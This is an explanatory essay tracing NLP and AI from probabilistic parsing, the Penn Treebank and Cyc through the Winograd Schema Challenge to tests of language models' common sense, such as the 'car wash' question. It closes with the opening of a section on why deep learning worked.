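| VP → V NP | 0.7 |
| VP → VP PP | 0.3 |
| NP → NP PP | 0.4 |
| PP → P NP | 1.0 |
| NP → astronomers | 0.1 |
| NP → stars | 0.18 |
| NP → ears | 0.18 |
| NP → telescopes | 0.1 |
| V → saw | 1.0 |
| P → with | 1.0 |

(A last rule, which makes "saw" a noun with probability 0.04, brings the NP rules to 1.) Their sentence is "Astronomers saw stars with ears". Leaving out the rules with probability 1, the two parses come to:

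- The stars have ears: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0009072
- The astronomers see with their ears: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0006804

The program selects the parse in which the stars have ears, which is odd but seems to be what the sentence means. Replacing "ears" with "telescopes" lowers the last factor in both products from 0.18 to 0.1, giving 0.000504 and 0.000378. The program therefore still selects the parse in which the stars have the telescopes. The two parses differ only in whether they use NP → NP PP or VP → VP PP, so the odds favor attaching the phrase to the stars by 4 to 3, whatever the last noun is.

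A sentence with thousands of parses slows the program less than one might expect. The program works from short stretches of words up to longer ones, and for each stretch it keeps only the most probable noun phrase, the most probable verb phrase and so on. It can safely discard the others because it multiplies the probabilities of the parts to get the probability of the whole, so a more probable part of the same kind always makes the whole more probable.

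### The Penn Treebank

To use real probabilities, researchers needed sentences that somebody had already parsed. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes the Penn Treebank, a collection of American English that had parse trees for about 2.9 million words by late 1992. Estimating a probability from such trees is mostly counting. If 30,000 out of 100,000 verb phrases consist of a shorter verb phrase followed by a prepositional phrase, the rule VP → VP PP gets a probability of 0.3.

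A hand-written parser called Fidditch produced a first draft of each tree, and annotators corrected it. Fidditch left most prepositional phrases unattached, including those that pose the telescope problem, because attaching them "almost always requires extrasyntactic information". The annotators attached them with a mouse. Marcus and his colleagues calculated that five part-time annotators, each correcting 750 words an hour for three hours a day, could produce about 2.5 million words a year.

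Each time the annotators attached a phrase, they used the kind of knowledge that Bar-Hillel had thought a machine could never have, such as how big toy boxes are. The Treebank recorded their decisions without anyone writing down the facts behind them.

Simple counting still worked badly. *Statistical Constituency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example from recorded telephone conversations, where 91% of subjects are pronouns but only 34% of objects are. A single probability that a noun phrase is a pronoun is therefore wrong for both subjects and objects. One remedy is to split the noun phrase category in two, depending on the phrase that contains it.

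That does not resolve the telescope example, because the right attachment depends on particular words. In "Workers dumped sacks into a bin", "into a bin" belongs with "dumped", while in "Fishermen caught tons of herring", "of herring" belongs with "tons". *Three Generative, Lexicalised Models for Statistical Parsing* (Collins, 1997) and *Statistical Parsing with a Context-free Grammar and Word Statistics* (Charniak, 1997) therefore labelled each phrase with its head, its most important word. The verb phrase in the first example becomes VP(dumped), so the program can learn that "dumped" often takes a phrase headed by "into".

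Statistical parsers had too few examples to learn from. The part of the Treebank that most parser researchers used, about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, contains "stocks plummeted" twice and "stocks skyrocketed" never. A program that relied on raw counts would treat the second as impossible. Collins broke each rule into small steps, so that the program first chooses the head and then adds the other parts one at a time. The program can then learn about "dumped … into" from sentences that don't mention sacks. Charniak blended estimates for specific words with estimates for broader groups of words. In Manning and Schütze's example, "profits" never occurs as the subject of "rose" in the training data, so the estimate for "rose" itself is 0. The estimate is 0.0035 for verbs similar to "rose" and 0.0006 for all verbs. The blended estimate is above zero, and it depends most on the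 specific word where there are enough examples of it.

### From 84% to 95%

The standard test uses section 23 of the *Wall Street Journal* text, which has 2,416 sentences. Programs train on about 40,000 other sentences from the same newspaper. A phrase in the program's parse counts as correct if the annotators' parse has a phrase with the same label and words. Precision (P) is the share of the program's phrases that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the annotators' phrases that the program found. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R).

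A few mistakes can lower this score sharply. Manning and Schütze discuss a parse of "Sales executives were examining the figures with great care yesterday" that attaches "with great care" to "the figures" and "yesterday" to "great care". Those two mistakes change the boundaries of so many phrases that only three of the eight phrases in the program's parse are correct, a precision of 37.5%.

*Head-Driven Statistical Models for Natural Language Parsing* (Collins, 2003) compares the early statistical parsers, starting with the one David Magerman published in 1995. Later parsers used neural networks, learned systems with very large numbers of parameters. *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* (Kitaev and Klein, 2018) also tried giving its network word representations that another network had learned from ordinary text without parse trees. *Efficient Constituency Parsing by Pointing*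 (2020) did the same with BERT, a larger network that Google had trained to fill in missing words.

| Parser | F1 on section 23 |
|---|---|
| Magerman, 1995 | 84.1 |
| Charniak, 1997 | 86.6 |
| Collins, 1997 model as revised in 2003 | 88.2 |
| Charniak, 2000 | 89.5 |
| Kitaev and Klein, 2018, Treebank only | 93.6 |
| Kitaev and Klein, 2018, with pre-trained representations | 95.1 |
| *Efficient Constituency Parsing by Pointing*, 2020, with BERT | 95.5 |

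Parsers' error rate fell by more than two-thirds in 25 years. In 1997, some researchers thought annotators' mistakes would keep parsers from scoring much above 87%.

Parsers were much less accurate on some constructions than their average scores suggest. Collins's parser found about 96% of the links between verbs and their subjects, but only 82% of those between prepositional phrases and the words they modify, and 61% of those between items joined by words like "and". The telescope sentence is ambiguous because of a prepositional phrase, so an average score of 90% overstates how reliably a parser would handle it. In about a third of sentences, even Charniak's parser of 2000 produced at least one phrase whose boundaries crossed those of a phrase the annotators had marked.

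### How much linguistics was in the data?

Statistical parsing depended on linguistic theory more than people often suggest, because linguists had already defined the categories, such as the noun phrase, that the programs counted. The Treebank's draft trees came from a hand-written grammar and included invisible elements from linguistic theory, such as a "trace" after "see" in "What did you see?", marking where the object would normally go. Marcus and his colleagues did not intend to favour any one theory, but the annotators still needed a common set of categories. A parser's score measures how well it reproduces those categories, so a parser built on a different theory of grammar could score badly even if it interpreted every sentence correctly.

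Collins also built linguistics into his parser. He used hand-written rules to find the head of each phrase, and he let the parser learn which complements a verb needs, as "put" needs both an object and a place. Without the information about complements or any measure of the distance between words, the parser's recall was 75% on a development set. Adding the information about complements raised it to 85%. Adding instead a crude check of whether a phrase stood next to its head raised it to 87%. The check did slightly better because in English the complement usually comes right after the head. Collins thought that using complements was nevertheless more correct, and that the check might fail in languages with freer word order.

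### Translation without grammar

Translation went the same way with less help from linguists. Around 1990 a group at IBM that included Peter Brown and Robert Mercer began translating French into English with statistics from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. To translate a sentence s, their method looks for the sentence t that maximises:

P(t) × P(s | t)

P(t) is the probability of t as a sentence in its language, which the program estimates from short runs of words. P(s | t) is the probability of s as a translation of t, which the program estimates by working out which words correspond in the parallel texts.

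Suppose such a program has to translate Bar-Hillel's sentence into French. A writing pen is *stylo* and a playpen is *parc*, which also means "park". Suppose also that P(pen | stylo) is 0.5 and P(pen | parc) is only 0.02, but "dans le parc" is 100 times as common in French as "dans le stylo". If everything else is equal, *parc* scores 0.02 × 100 = 2 and *stylo* scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The program correctly chooses *parc*, mainly because French text often mentions parks. By the same calculation, it wrongly chooses *parc* for "The ink was in the pen".

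Later statistical systems translated groups of words together, which corrected many such errors. From about 2014 researchers replaced these systems with neural networks, and Google Translate began to switch in 2016. A neural translator reads the whole source sentence and produces the translation one word at a time. Each choice can depend on every word in the source, so "box" and "ink" can lead to different translations of "pen". Nobody has to supply a parse, a dictionary or a list of object sizes. Language models now translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly, but this proves little by itself because the example is famous and probably appears in their training text.

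### Why programs stopped needing parse trees

Most engineers had wanted parse trees only as a step towards something else, such as a translation or an answer. A traditional system parsed a sentence, worked out its meaning from the parse and then produced the result. If the parser attached a phrase such as "with the telescope" to the wrong word, the later stages usually couldn't recover. Each stage also needed its own rules or labelled data, and parse trees were expensive to produce. Engineers can instead train one network to go straight from the input to the result, without specifying the steps in between.

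A language model's basic training is to predict the next word in ordinary text. This training needs no annotated sentences, so it can use far more text than anyone could annotate. Grammar helps with this task. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word is more likely to be "are" than "is", and a program can predict that reliably only if it distinguishes the subject from the nearest noun.

But a model that writes fluent English may still be bad at writing out parse trees. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2025) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did poorly when asked for Treebank-style parses and sometimes produced invalid trees. These models are now old, and the test partly measured whether they could follow the Treebank's conventions, which a model can learn from examples. *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence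 Constituent Parsing* (2026) trained general-purpose text models to turn a sentence into a bracketed version of itself. They performed competitively with leading purpose-built parsers without using a special parsing algorithm.

Researchers still use parsers. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) used Kitaev and Klein's parser to prepare training data for experiments on how people read, and described it as a state-of-the-art parser eight years after its publication.

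### Is there a grammar inside a language model?

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers, and researchers have tried to recover the parse tree from these lists. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the "structural probe", a small program that learns to transform the numbers so that the distance between two words is small when they are close together in the tree. A later version also uses the angle between two words to identify the type of relation, such as subject or object. These probes recover much of the structure that linguists had proposed. But researchers have mostly reported average scores on ordinary text, where related words are often side by side, so a probe could do fairly well by linking neighbours. According to the paper, it is unclear whether probes detect abstract syntax or cruder regularities.

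A model might also contain a tree that plays no part in its predictions. To test for this, researchers change the numbers inside the model and see whether its output changes. For example, they can run a model on "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", then copy one component from the second run into the first. If the model now predicts "are" after the singular phrase, that component affects agreement between subject and verb. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) explains distributed alignment search, a method that learns where such a component lies. It did best in an earlier comparison of methods across many grammatical constructions.

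Such experiments give better evidence than probes that models use something like grammar, though they also suggest that it isn't quite the grammar in textbooks. *Filling in the Mechanisms* reports an earlier finding that a transplant has a stronger effect if the subjects of both sentences are living things, or if neither is. A purely grammatical mechanism would not depend on whether the subjects are living things. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models of several languages and finds mechanisms that follow typology, linguists' classification of languages by structure.

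Engineers built parsers without writing a complete grammar, and linguists may now recover parts of one from those parsers, though they still need linguistic theory to know what to look for.

### Chomsky and Norvig

Statistical work on language predates statistical parsers. In an overview of the field, Brill and Mooney describe how earlier linguists studied the contexts in which words occur, and how this research declined after Chomsky redefined the goals of linguistics in the late 1950s. Chomsky never accepted the return of statistical methods. At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary in 2011, he said that statistical models of language had some successes and many failures, and he criticised researchers who considered a model successful if it approximated "unanalyzed data".

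Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had spent about 14 years trying to make logical rules work for language before he turned to statistical models. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig (2011) answers the speech and Chomsky's older arguments. In the most famous of these, Chomsky pointed out in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had never come across either. He concluded that statistics could not explain the difference. But Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text that rated the grammatical version about 200,000 times as probable. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model trained on books published before 1955, which could not contain Chomsky's sentence, and the grammatical version was still about 10,000 times as probable.

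Another of Chomsky's arguments was sound but narrower than he thought. English allows "I never, ever, ever fiddle" and "She never, ever, ever fiddles", with as many "evers" as the speaker likes. A model that looks back only a fixed number of words can't reliably make the verb agree with its subject once enough "evers" separate them. Norvig agrees, but a probabilistic context-free grammar doesn't have this limit.

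Chomsky and Norvig mainly disagree over what a theory of language is for. Chomsky compares collecting observations to collecting butterflies, which is harmless but no substitute for finding "explanatory principles". He wants to know what about the human mind makes language possible. Norvig replies that accurate description is a large part of science, and that success in engineering is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He also argues that language is less tidy than Chomsky's rules. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, yet someone wrote "It quaked her bowels". A strict grammar has to reject that sentence or accept many bad ones, whereas a probabilistic grammar can treat it as rare.

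Norvig has the stronger argument on whether statistics can capture grammar, and later language models have strengthened it. But Chomsky is right that predicting sentences well doesn't explain how children learn to speak. Norvig's own example shows why people might want more than accurate answers. If every justice of the US Supreme Court shakes hands with every other, a table can list the number of handshakes for any attendance from none to nine, and the formula n(n − 1)/2 gives the same numbers. If Congress adds a tenth justice, the formula still works, giving 45, but the table has no entry for ten. A language model is much better than a table because it can handle new sentences, but nobody can work out from its parameters, as anyone can from the formula, what it will do in a case unlike those in its training.

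## How far have learned systems acquired common sense without a theory of it?

Bar-Hillel dismissed the "universal encyclopedia" that a translating machine would need, but other researchers tried to write one. Hayes, for example, proposed in 1979 to put everyday physical knowledge into logic, a plan that McDermott attacked in 1987. Hayes called it naive physics because people use such knowledge to carry a cup of coffee across a room without having studied physics.

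Hayes worked on liquids, which are hard to describe in logic because they don't keep their shape or stay separate. If someone pours two glasses of water into a jug, there are no longer two separate things to name. Hayes instead named the places that hold liquid. A lake is then whatever water fills a certain hollow, and it stays the same lake while water flows in and out.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, later proposed a smaller exercise. A cook knocks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, pulls the shell apart and lets the contents fall in. The axioms should imply that the egg ends up in the bowl and the shell in the cook's hands. With few changes, they should also give the right answer if the bowl is upside down or made of paper, if the egg is hard-boiled, or if the cook tries it with a coconut. Most adults can answer all of these variants straight away,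 but the solutions that several logicians published took dozens of axioms and covered only some of them.

### Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Two years later he guessed that it would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported about a million axioms after about 100 person-years of work. One is that you have to be awake to eat. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, though half a table isn't a table. Lenat pointed out that nobody prints such facts, even for children, and that saying one aloud would confuse or insult people.

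His staff therefore had to find the facts indirectly, by looking for places where a writer had relied on the reader to know something. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." The head must be the horse's. If "roof" replaces "head", the roof must be the barn's. So horses have heads, barns don't, and barns have roofs. A Cyc employee would write this in logic, generalise it to animals, and add that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse. (This Marcus is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and not the Marcus of the Penn Treebank.)

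General rules saved the staff a lot of typing. Recording that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would have taken around 100 million rules. Instead, the staff loaded the biological classification and added one rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc reasons with the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc assumes that the person isn't, and looks for a contradiction:

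1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter.
2. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that she took her first step.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, so the person is happy.
4. Happy people smile, which contradicts the assumption.

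Cyc can print these steps as an explanation of its answer. But each axiom is true only by default, since some parents don't love their children and some happy people don't smile. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. They also report that Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long. Errors accumulate over these steps, as they do in Juba's framework. If each step independently holds in 99% of cases, all hundred hold in only 37% of cases (0.99^100).

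Speed was another difficulty. Cyc's language can express nearly anything that English can, and a general theorem prover for such a language is extremely slow. So the staff wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one that looks up whether one place is inside another and one that balances chemical equations, and kept the general prover as a last resort. Lenat recalls in a footnote that the general prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so about ten years before he wrote, the team "quietly turned the general theorem prover off", with no effect except that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

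By then Cyc was far larger than Lenat had first planned. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post quoting an essay by Yuxi Liu, puts it at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. At roughly $7 an assertion, adding the many that are still missing would be expensive. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would start learning on its own by reading once it contained enough knowledge, but it never did.

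Cyc did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes its work for banks. Cyc flagged a possible case of insider trading because an old organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and it had a rule that people who sit together know each other. But few outsiders could examine Cyc. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram (2023) called it a "magnificent experiment" and admitted that he had never managed to use it. In *Cyc*, Liu found no evidence that the system had general intelligence and blamed the company's secrecy for making matters worse.

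Lenat gave his own assessment in the paper with Marcus, which appeared a month before he died. He conceded that the team had fallen into a "trap" by assuming that one way of representing knowledge would be enough, which led them to look for a fast general reasoning method that probably doesn't exist. He still thought language models needed something like Cyc to check and explain their answers. But he no longer presented Cyc as a complete route to general AI, and he and Marcus concluded that a trustworthy system would have to combine the two approaches.

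### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a logician who had worked on Reiter's approach to the frame problem, proposed a test of whether a program had common sense, however its makers had built it. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis of 1972. His best-known schema is a pair of sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
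- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The program has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), co-written by some of the test's designers, explains why this seemed so hard to fake. Only one word differs between the sentences, so every other clue points to the same answer in both. A program that always picks the nearest noun, for instance, gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a program should score 50%, the same as guessing.

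The rules also excluded sentences that a program could resolve by word association. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" was ruled out because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The remaining sentences seemed to require knowledge. To understand the trophy sentences, a reader apparently has to know that a thing won't fit in a container if the thing is too big or the container too small. In another schema, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, but Charlie acts as though it never happened. Working out that "he" is Bob if "he" is hurt, but Charlie if "he" is ungrateful, takes some knowledge of money and gratitude. The designers assumed that a program able to handle all of these schemas would have a large stock of common sense and a way to reason with it.

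Six programs entered the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition, in 2016, and the best got 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge for the examples already published and did no better than chance on new ones. A later experiment shows that the logical approach worked only after a person had done most of the understanding. A reasoning program solved 84.2% of the schemas when a person had prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than 50% when another program prepared the sentences.

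Language models then improved very quickly. These are scores on the standard set of 273 sentences:

| Date | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules and web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small custom language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
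| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are OpenAI models that predict the next word. RoBERTa is an improved version of BERT. In one study, people scored 92.1% on about half of the same sentences.

WinoGrande, the dataset behind the 90.1%, was an attempt to make the test hard again. Davis could write only about three good schemas an hour, so Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues paid people online to write about 44,000 sentences, giving each writer a random topic to keep the sentences varied. To try to remove the easy ones, they used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then trained many simple programs to guess the answers from those numbers. They threw out sentences that more than three-quarters of these programs got right, and repeated the process until about 12,000 were left. People scored 94% on WinoGrande, while the best program scored 79.1% in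 2019 and 91.3% in 2021.

### What the test had failed to measure

Some of the sentences were easier than intended. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The word "roof" often appears with "repaired" and "tree" doesn't, so a system can answer without reasoning. Researchers found such shortcuts in 37 of the 273 standard sentences. WinoGrande had more of these shortcuts, despite the filtering. One of its sentences begins "The doctor diagnosed Justin with bipolar and Robert with anxiety", and the system has to decide which of them had terrible nerves. The filter also often removed only one sentence of a pair, so 56% of the final questions had no partner. Levesque's argument that other clues can't help depends on having both sentences, so it doesn't apply to those questions.

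Kocijan and colleagues think the larger mistake was to assume that a machine must do a task the way people do. People seem to use common sense to work out pronouns, so the test's designers took success with pronouns as evidence of common sense. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in 2011 to warn that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and learn little about understanding. Ed Hovy also warned that a smart graduate student could probably solve the problem, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

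They also point out that a model with extra training on pronouns may be able to apply what it learned only to pronouns. Such a model might link "too small" to the suitcase but be unable to help someone pack one. In 2022, models that chose the right noun often couldn't identify the correct explanation for that choice. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues tightened the scoring and the training conditions, performance dropped substantially.

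The post-mortem is convincing about the test but less so about the models. GPT-3 scored 88.3% without extra training on pronouns, so tricks for pronouns cannot easily explain its score. It may have seen some of the schemas, which had been on the web since 2011, but that would not explain why language models later handled so many everyday questions that nobody had turned into a test.

### How predicting words can teach facts about the world

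A language model in training gives a probability to every word that might come next. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. Suppose the text is "The vase wouldn't fit in the box, so she found a bigger one." The penalty is 2.30 if the model gave "bigger" a probability of 0.1, and 0.22 if it gave 0.8. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this penalty over an enormous amount of text.

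The training text includes sentences about sofas that don't fit through doors, feet that don't fit into shoes and files that don't fit on disks. A model could memorise each sentence separately, but that would not help with a new sentence about a cello and a taxi. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers inside the model, so an adjustment to its parameters that helps with sofas tends to help with cellos too. After enough adjustments, the model behaves roughly as if it contained a rule about sizes and containers, although nobody wrote the rule or labelled an example of it.

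To solve a schema with such a model, a researcher can replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. If "because the trophy is too large" is more probable than "because the suitcase is too large", the model's answer is the trophy. The small language models of 2018 got their 63.7% this way.

Learning to predict the next word partly answers Lenat's worry that nobody prints the obvious. Hardly anyone writes that horses have heads and barns don't, but people do write about horses' heads and barns' roofs, and a model that mixes them up will predict badly. Lenat's staff searched texts for passages that rely on such unstated facts and wrote the facts down one at a time. Training uses millions of passages of the same kind without stating the facts.

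But we can't tell from the explanation which patterns a given model has learned. A model with a general rule about containers and a model with many narrow habits could incur nearly the same penalty on familiar text and differ only on unusual questions. People also write more about surprising things than normal ones, so a two-headed calf gets more attention than the millions with one head. And training rewards the likely continuation, which is usually but not always sensible. In most texts about short distances, for example, people walk, so walking can be the likely answer even when driving makes more sense.

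### Testing language models on the frame problem

Researchers have also tested language models on both versions of the frame problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tests the philosophers' version, which is about finding what is relevant. The prompt asks the model to guide a visitor to the library in a city where ten things are going on. For example, a car has broken down in the street, a shopping mall is giving away ice cream, the trains are late, and an apartment building might collapse at any moment. The model has to decide which facts affect the route. It then has to revise its plan when the path past the café closes and the visitor also wants to catch a train to a museum.

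Oka gave this to 13 models five times each, without any worked examples. Each answer could earn up to 60 points, 10 for each of six qualities such as picking out relevant information and adapting to the changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Small models that run on personal computers did much worse. The best, Microsoft's Phi-3, averaged 28.0, and an older one got 0 every time.

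The ranking is believable, but the scores don't mean much. GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own, although Oka hid the models' names. It gave 28 points to Phi-3 and 19 to a compressed version of Phi-3, though Oka says their answers had the same content on the surface. The prompt includes no map, so nobody can check whether a route is the best one. A more basic problem is that Oka supplied a list of ten facts. Dennett's robot had thousands to sort through, and Fodor asked how anyone gets from everything they know to a list that short.

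The logicians' version is easier to score. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024, on puzzles about toy domains, such as stacking blocks or moving crates between depots by truck. Each puzzle has a starting state and up to 19 actions, followed by a question about the result. On the short block puzzles, which had at most five actions, GPT-4o already answered 89% to 97% of questions correctly, depending on the type of question. It did worse on some of the longer puzzles. In a domain called Mystery, it correctly answered only 45.5% of the questions about the effects of actions.

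ProRAC is a procedure meant to get better answers from the same model. The model first extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question. Then, for each action in turn, it checks whether the action is possible and writes out the complete new state. Finally, it compares the question with the final state. This raised GPT-4o's score on the Mystery questions from 45.5% to 91.3%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 52.2% to 100%. But in a domain with a long list of connected locations, GPT-4o's score for keeping track of the whole state fell from 80% to 53%. Wu and Liu also found wrong answers in one benchmark's answer key and corrected the ones they noticed, so small differences between scores aren't very reliable.

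The paper sorts the models' mistakes under three problems that logicians had already named. Sometimes a model had an action change the state of an unrelated object, or fail to change one it should have, which the paper relates to the frame problem. Sometimes a model missed an indirect effect, which is the ramification problem. For example, it might move a block to the table and not register that the block underneath was now uncovered. And sometimes a model, especially GPT-4o mini, invented an extra condition and declared a possible action impossible, which the paper relates to the qualification problem.

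These parallels slightly overstate the resemblance, because the language models' errors are not really the old problems. The logicians' frame problem was how to state what stays the same, and a program using Reiter's axiom never omits a block from the state. A language model that omits one is making a bookkeeping error. The qualification problem arises because nobody can list every condition for an action, but ProRAC's users write the conditions in English beforehand, and a model that adds another has misread them. ProRAC also rewrites the whole state after every action, which is the inefficiency Thielscher complained about. But once someone had written the axioms, a logic program would have solved these puzzles correctly every time, whereas the language models made mistakes even when given the rules.

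### Walk or drive?

By 2026 people were testing whether models account for conditions that a question leaves unstated. One question asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the question came from a post on the social network Mastodon, whose author had tried it on four AI systems and got "walk" from all of them. In the long discussion that followed on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, some commenters brought up the frame problem. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes one model's reasoning that starting the car and finding a space would take longer than walking.

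In February 2026 Opper, a company that sells access to many models, put the car wash question to 53 of them, making each choose between "walk" and "drive". *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that only 11 chose "drive", which is correct because the car has to be there to be washed. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, felix089 reported that only five of those 11 were consistently right when every model was run ten more times. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while the newer GPT-5.2 was always wrong. Opper also put the question to about 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive", so people did better than most of the models.

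*The Model Says Walk* (March 2026) helps to explain the error. It varied the distance in the car wash question and in a similar question about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. A model that treated the car as essential would favour driving to the car wash just as strongly at every distance. Instead, all seven models' preference for walking fell as the distance grew, in much the same way for the car wash as for the coffee shop. The car wash did shift the odds towards driving, by a factor of between about 7 and 24,000 depending on the model, but the shift was roughly the same at every distance. The models treated the need for the car as one more consideration to weigh against the short walk, and at 100 metres six of the seven still preferred walking.

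The wording around the question can matter more than the choice of model. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short prompt that makes the model reason in set stages. With this prompt alone, the model recommended driving in all 100 trials. The paper also tested the same prompt inside two longer sets of instructions, like those a company might write for a real product. The model then recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one set and 6 of 20 with the other.

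A result on one question could be a fluke, so *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 others like it. In each, someone plans to do something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-powered car at a petrol station, and the prompt includes numbers that suggest a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and declines to produce a plan. In July 2026, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% and the worst model passed 8.8%. Models did worse when prompts contained more irrelevant numbers.

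These percentages do not measure the error rate in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues tested each candidate question on a strong model, kept the ones it got wrong and rewrote the ones it got right. They state that they designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common those weaknesses are.

They also argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They took cases in which a model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, and asked it again without the misleading details. More than 90% of the new answers were right. This is good evidence for those cases, but it's hardly surprising that a model could name a problem it had already noticed. The experiment did not cover answers that went ahead without mentioning any problem, which made up 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers. Their other experiment provides better evidence. Telling the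 models to check first whether the task was feasible raised scores substantially on the whole test. That instruction contained no facts about spoons or cars, so the models must already have had many of the facts they needed.

### Davis and Marcus's objections

Davis and Gary Marcus, who helped write the Winograd post-mortem, have argued for years that language models lack dependable common sense. Their main argument in that paper is that common-sense knowledge is general. The facts about containers are the same for a trophy in a suitcase, a picture on a page and a litre of milk in a bottle, and a person who knows them can use them to read a story, pack a bag or program a robot. A system that uses them for one of these tasks but not another doesn't have them in the way people do.

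Many of the critics' examples are out of date. Lenat and Marcus reported in 2023 that ChatGPT said Romeo kills himself but, when asked whether he dies during the play, said there was no way to know. That error is a poor basis for judging later models. In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues wrote that success with the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards common sense in general. That was strictly true, but the same method later produced much broader competence with larger models and more training. There is much less evidence for Marcus's preferred remedy of adding something like Cyc, since nobody has shown that it would prevent these errors.

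Still, the car wash results support the argument about generality. Sonnet 4.6 gave the right reason for driving in all 100 trials with the short prompt, so it had the fact it needed, but it failed to use that fact when unrelated instructions surrounded the question. Fodor's question about relevance therefore still applies to a system that usually judges relevance correctly.

Language models now answer most everyday questions correctly, and their scores have risen on nearly every test researchers have devised. But nobody can tell from a model's correct answers which ordinary question it will get wrong. People's mistakes are easier to predict. Someone who can explain what a car wash is for will almost certainly bring the car, at least if they stop to think, and it wouldn't occur to us to check whether they still would after reading a page of company instructions.

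## Why did learning work where theory had stalled, and does that bear on alignment?

Researchers still lack a fundamental understanding of why deep learning, the training of large neural networks, "works astonishingly well" (Poggio 2026, *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*). They do have partial explanations, and these matter for alignment because the explanations differ on which problems learning can handle.

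### Data, computing power and mess

The simplest explanation is the amount of data. "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) argued that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. One of its examples was a program that fills a hole in a photograph, such as the gap left by removing a parked car, with a piece of a similar photograph. The same method did badly with thousands of photographs to choose from and well with millions.

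Large collections of text help so much because most phrases are rare. A phrase that turns up once in ten million words will probably be missing from a million-word corpus like the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank. It should turn up about 100,000 times in the trillion words of web text from which Google had published word counts.

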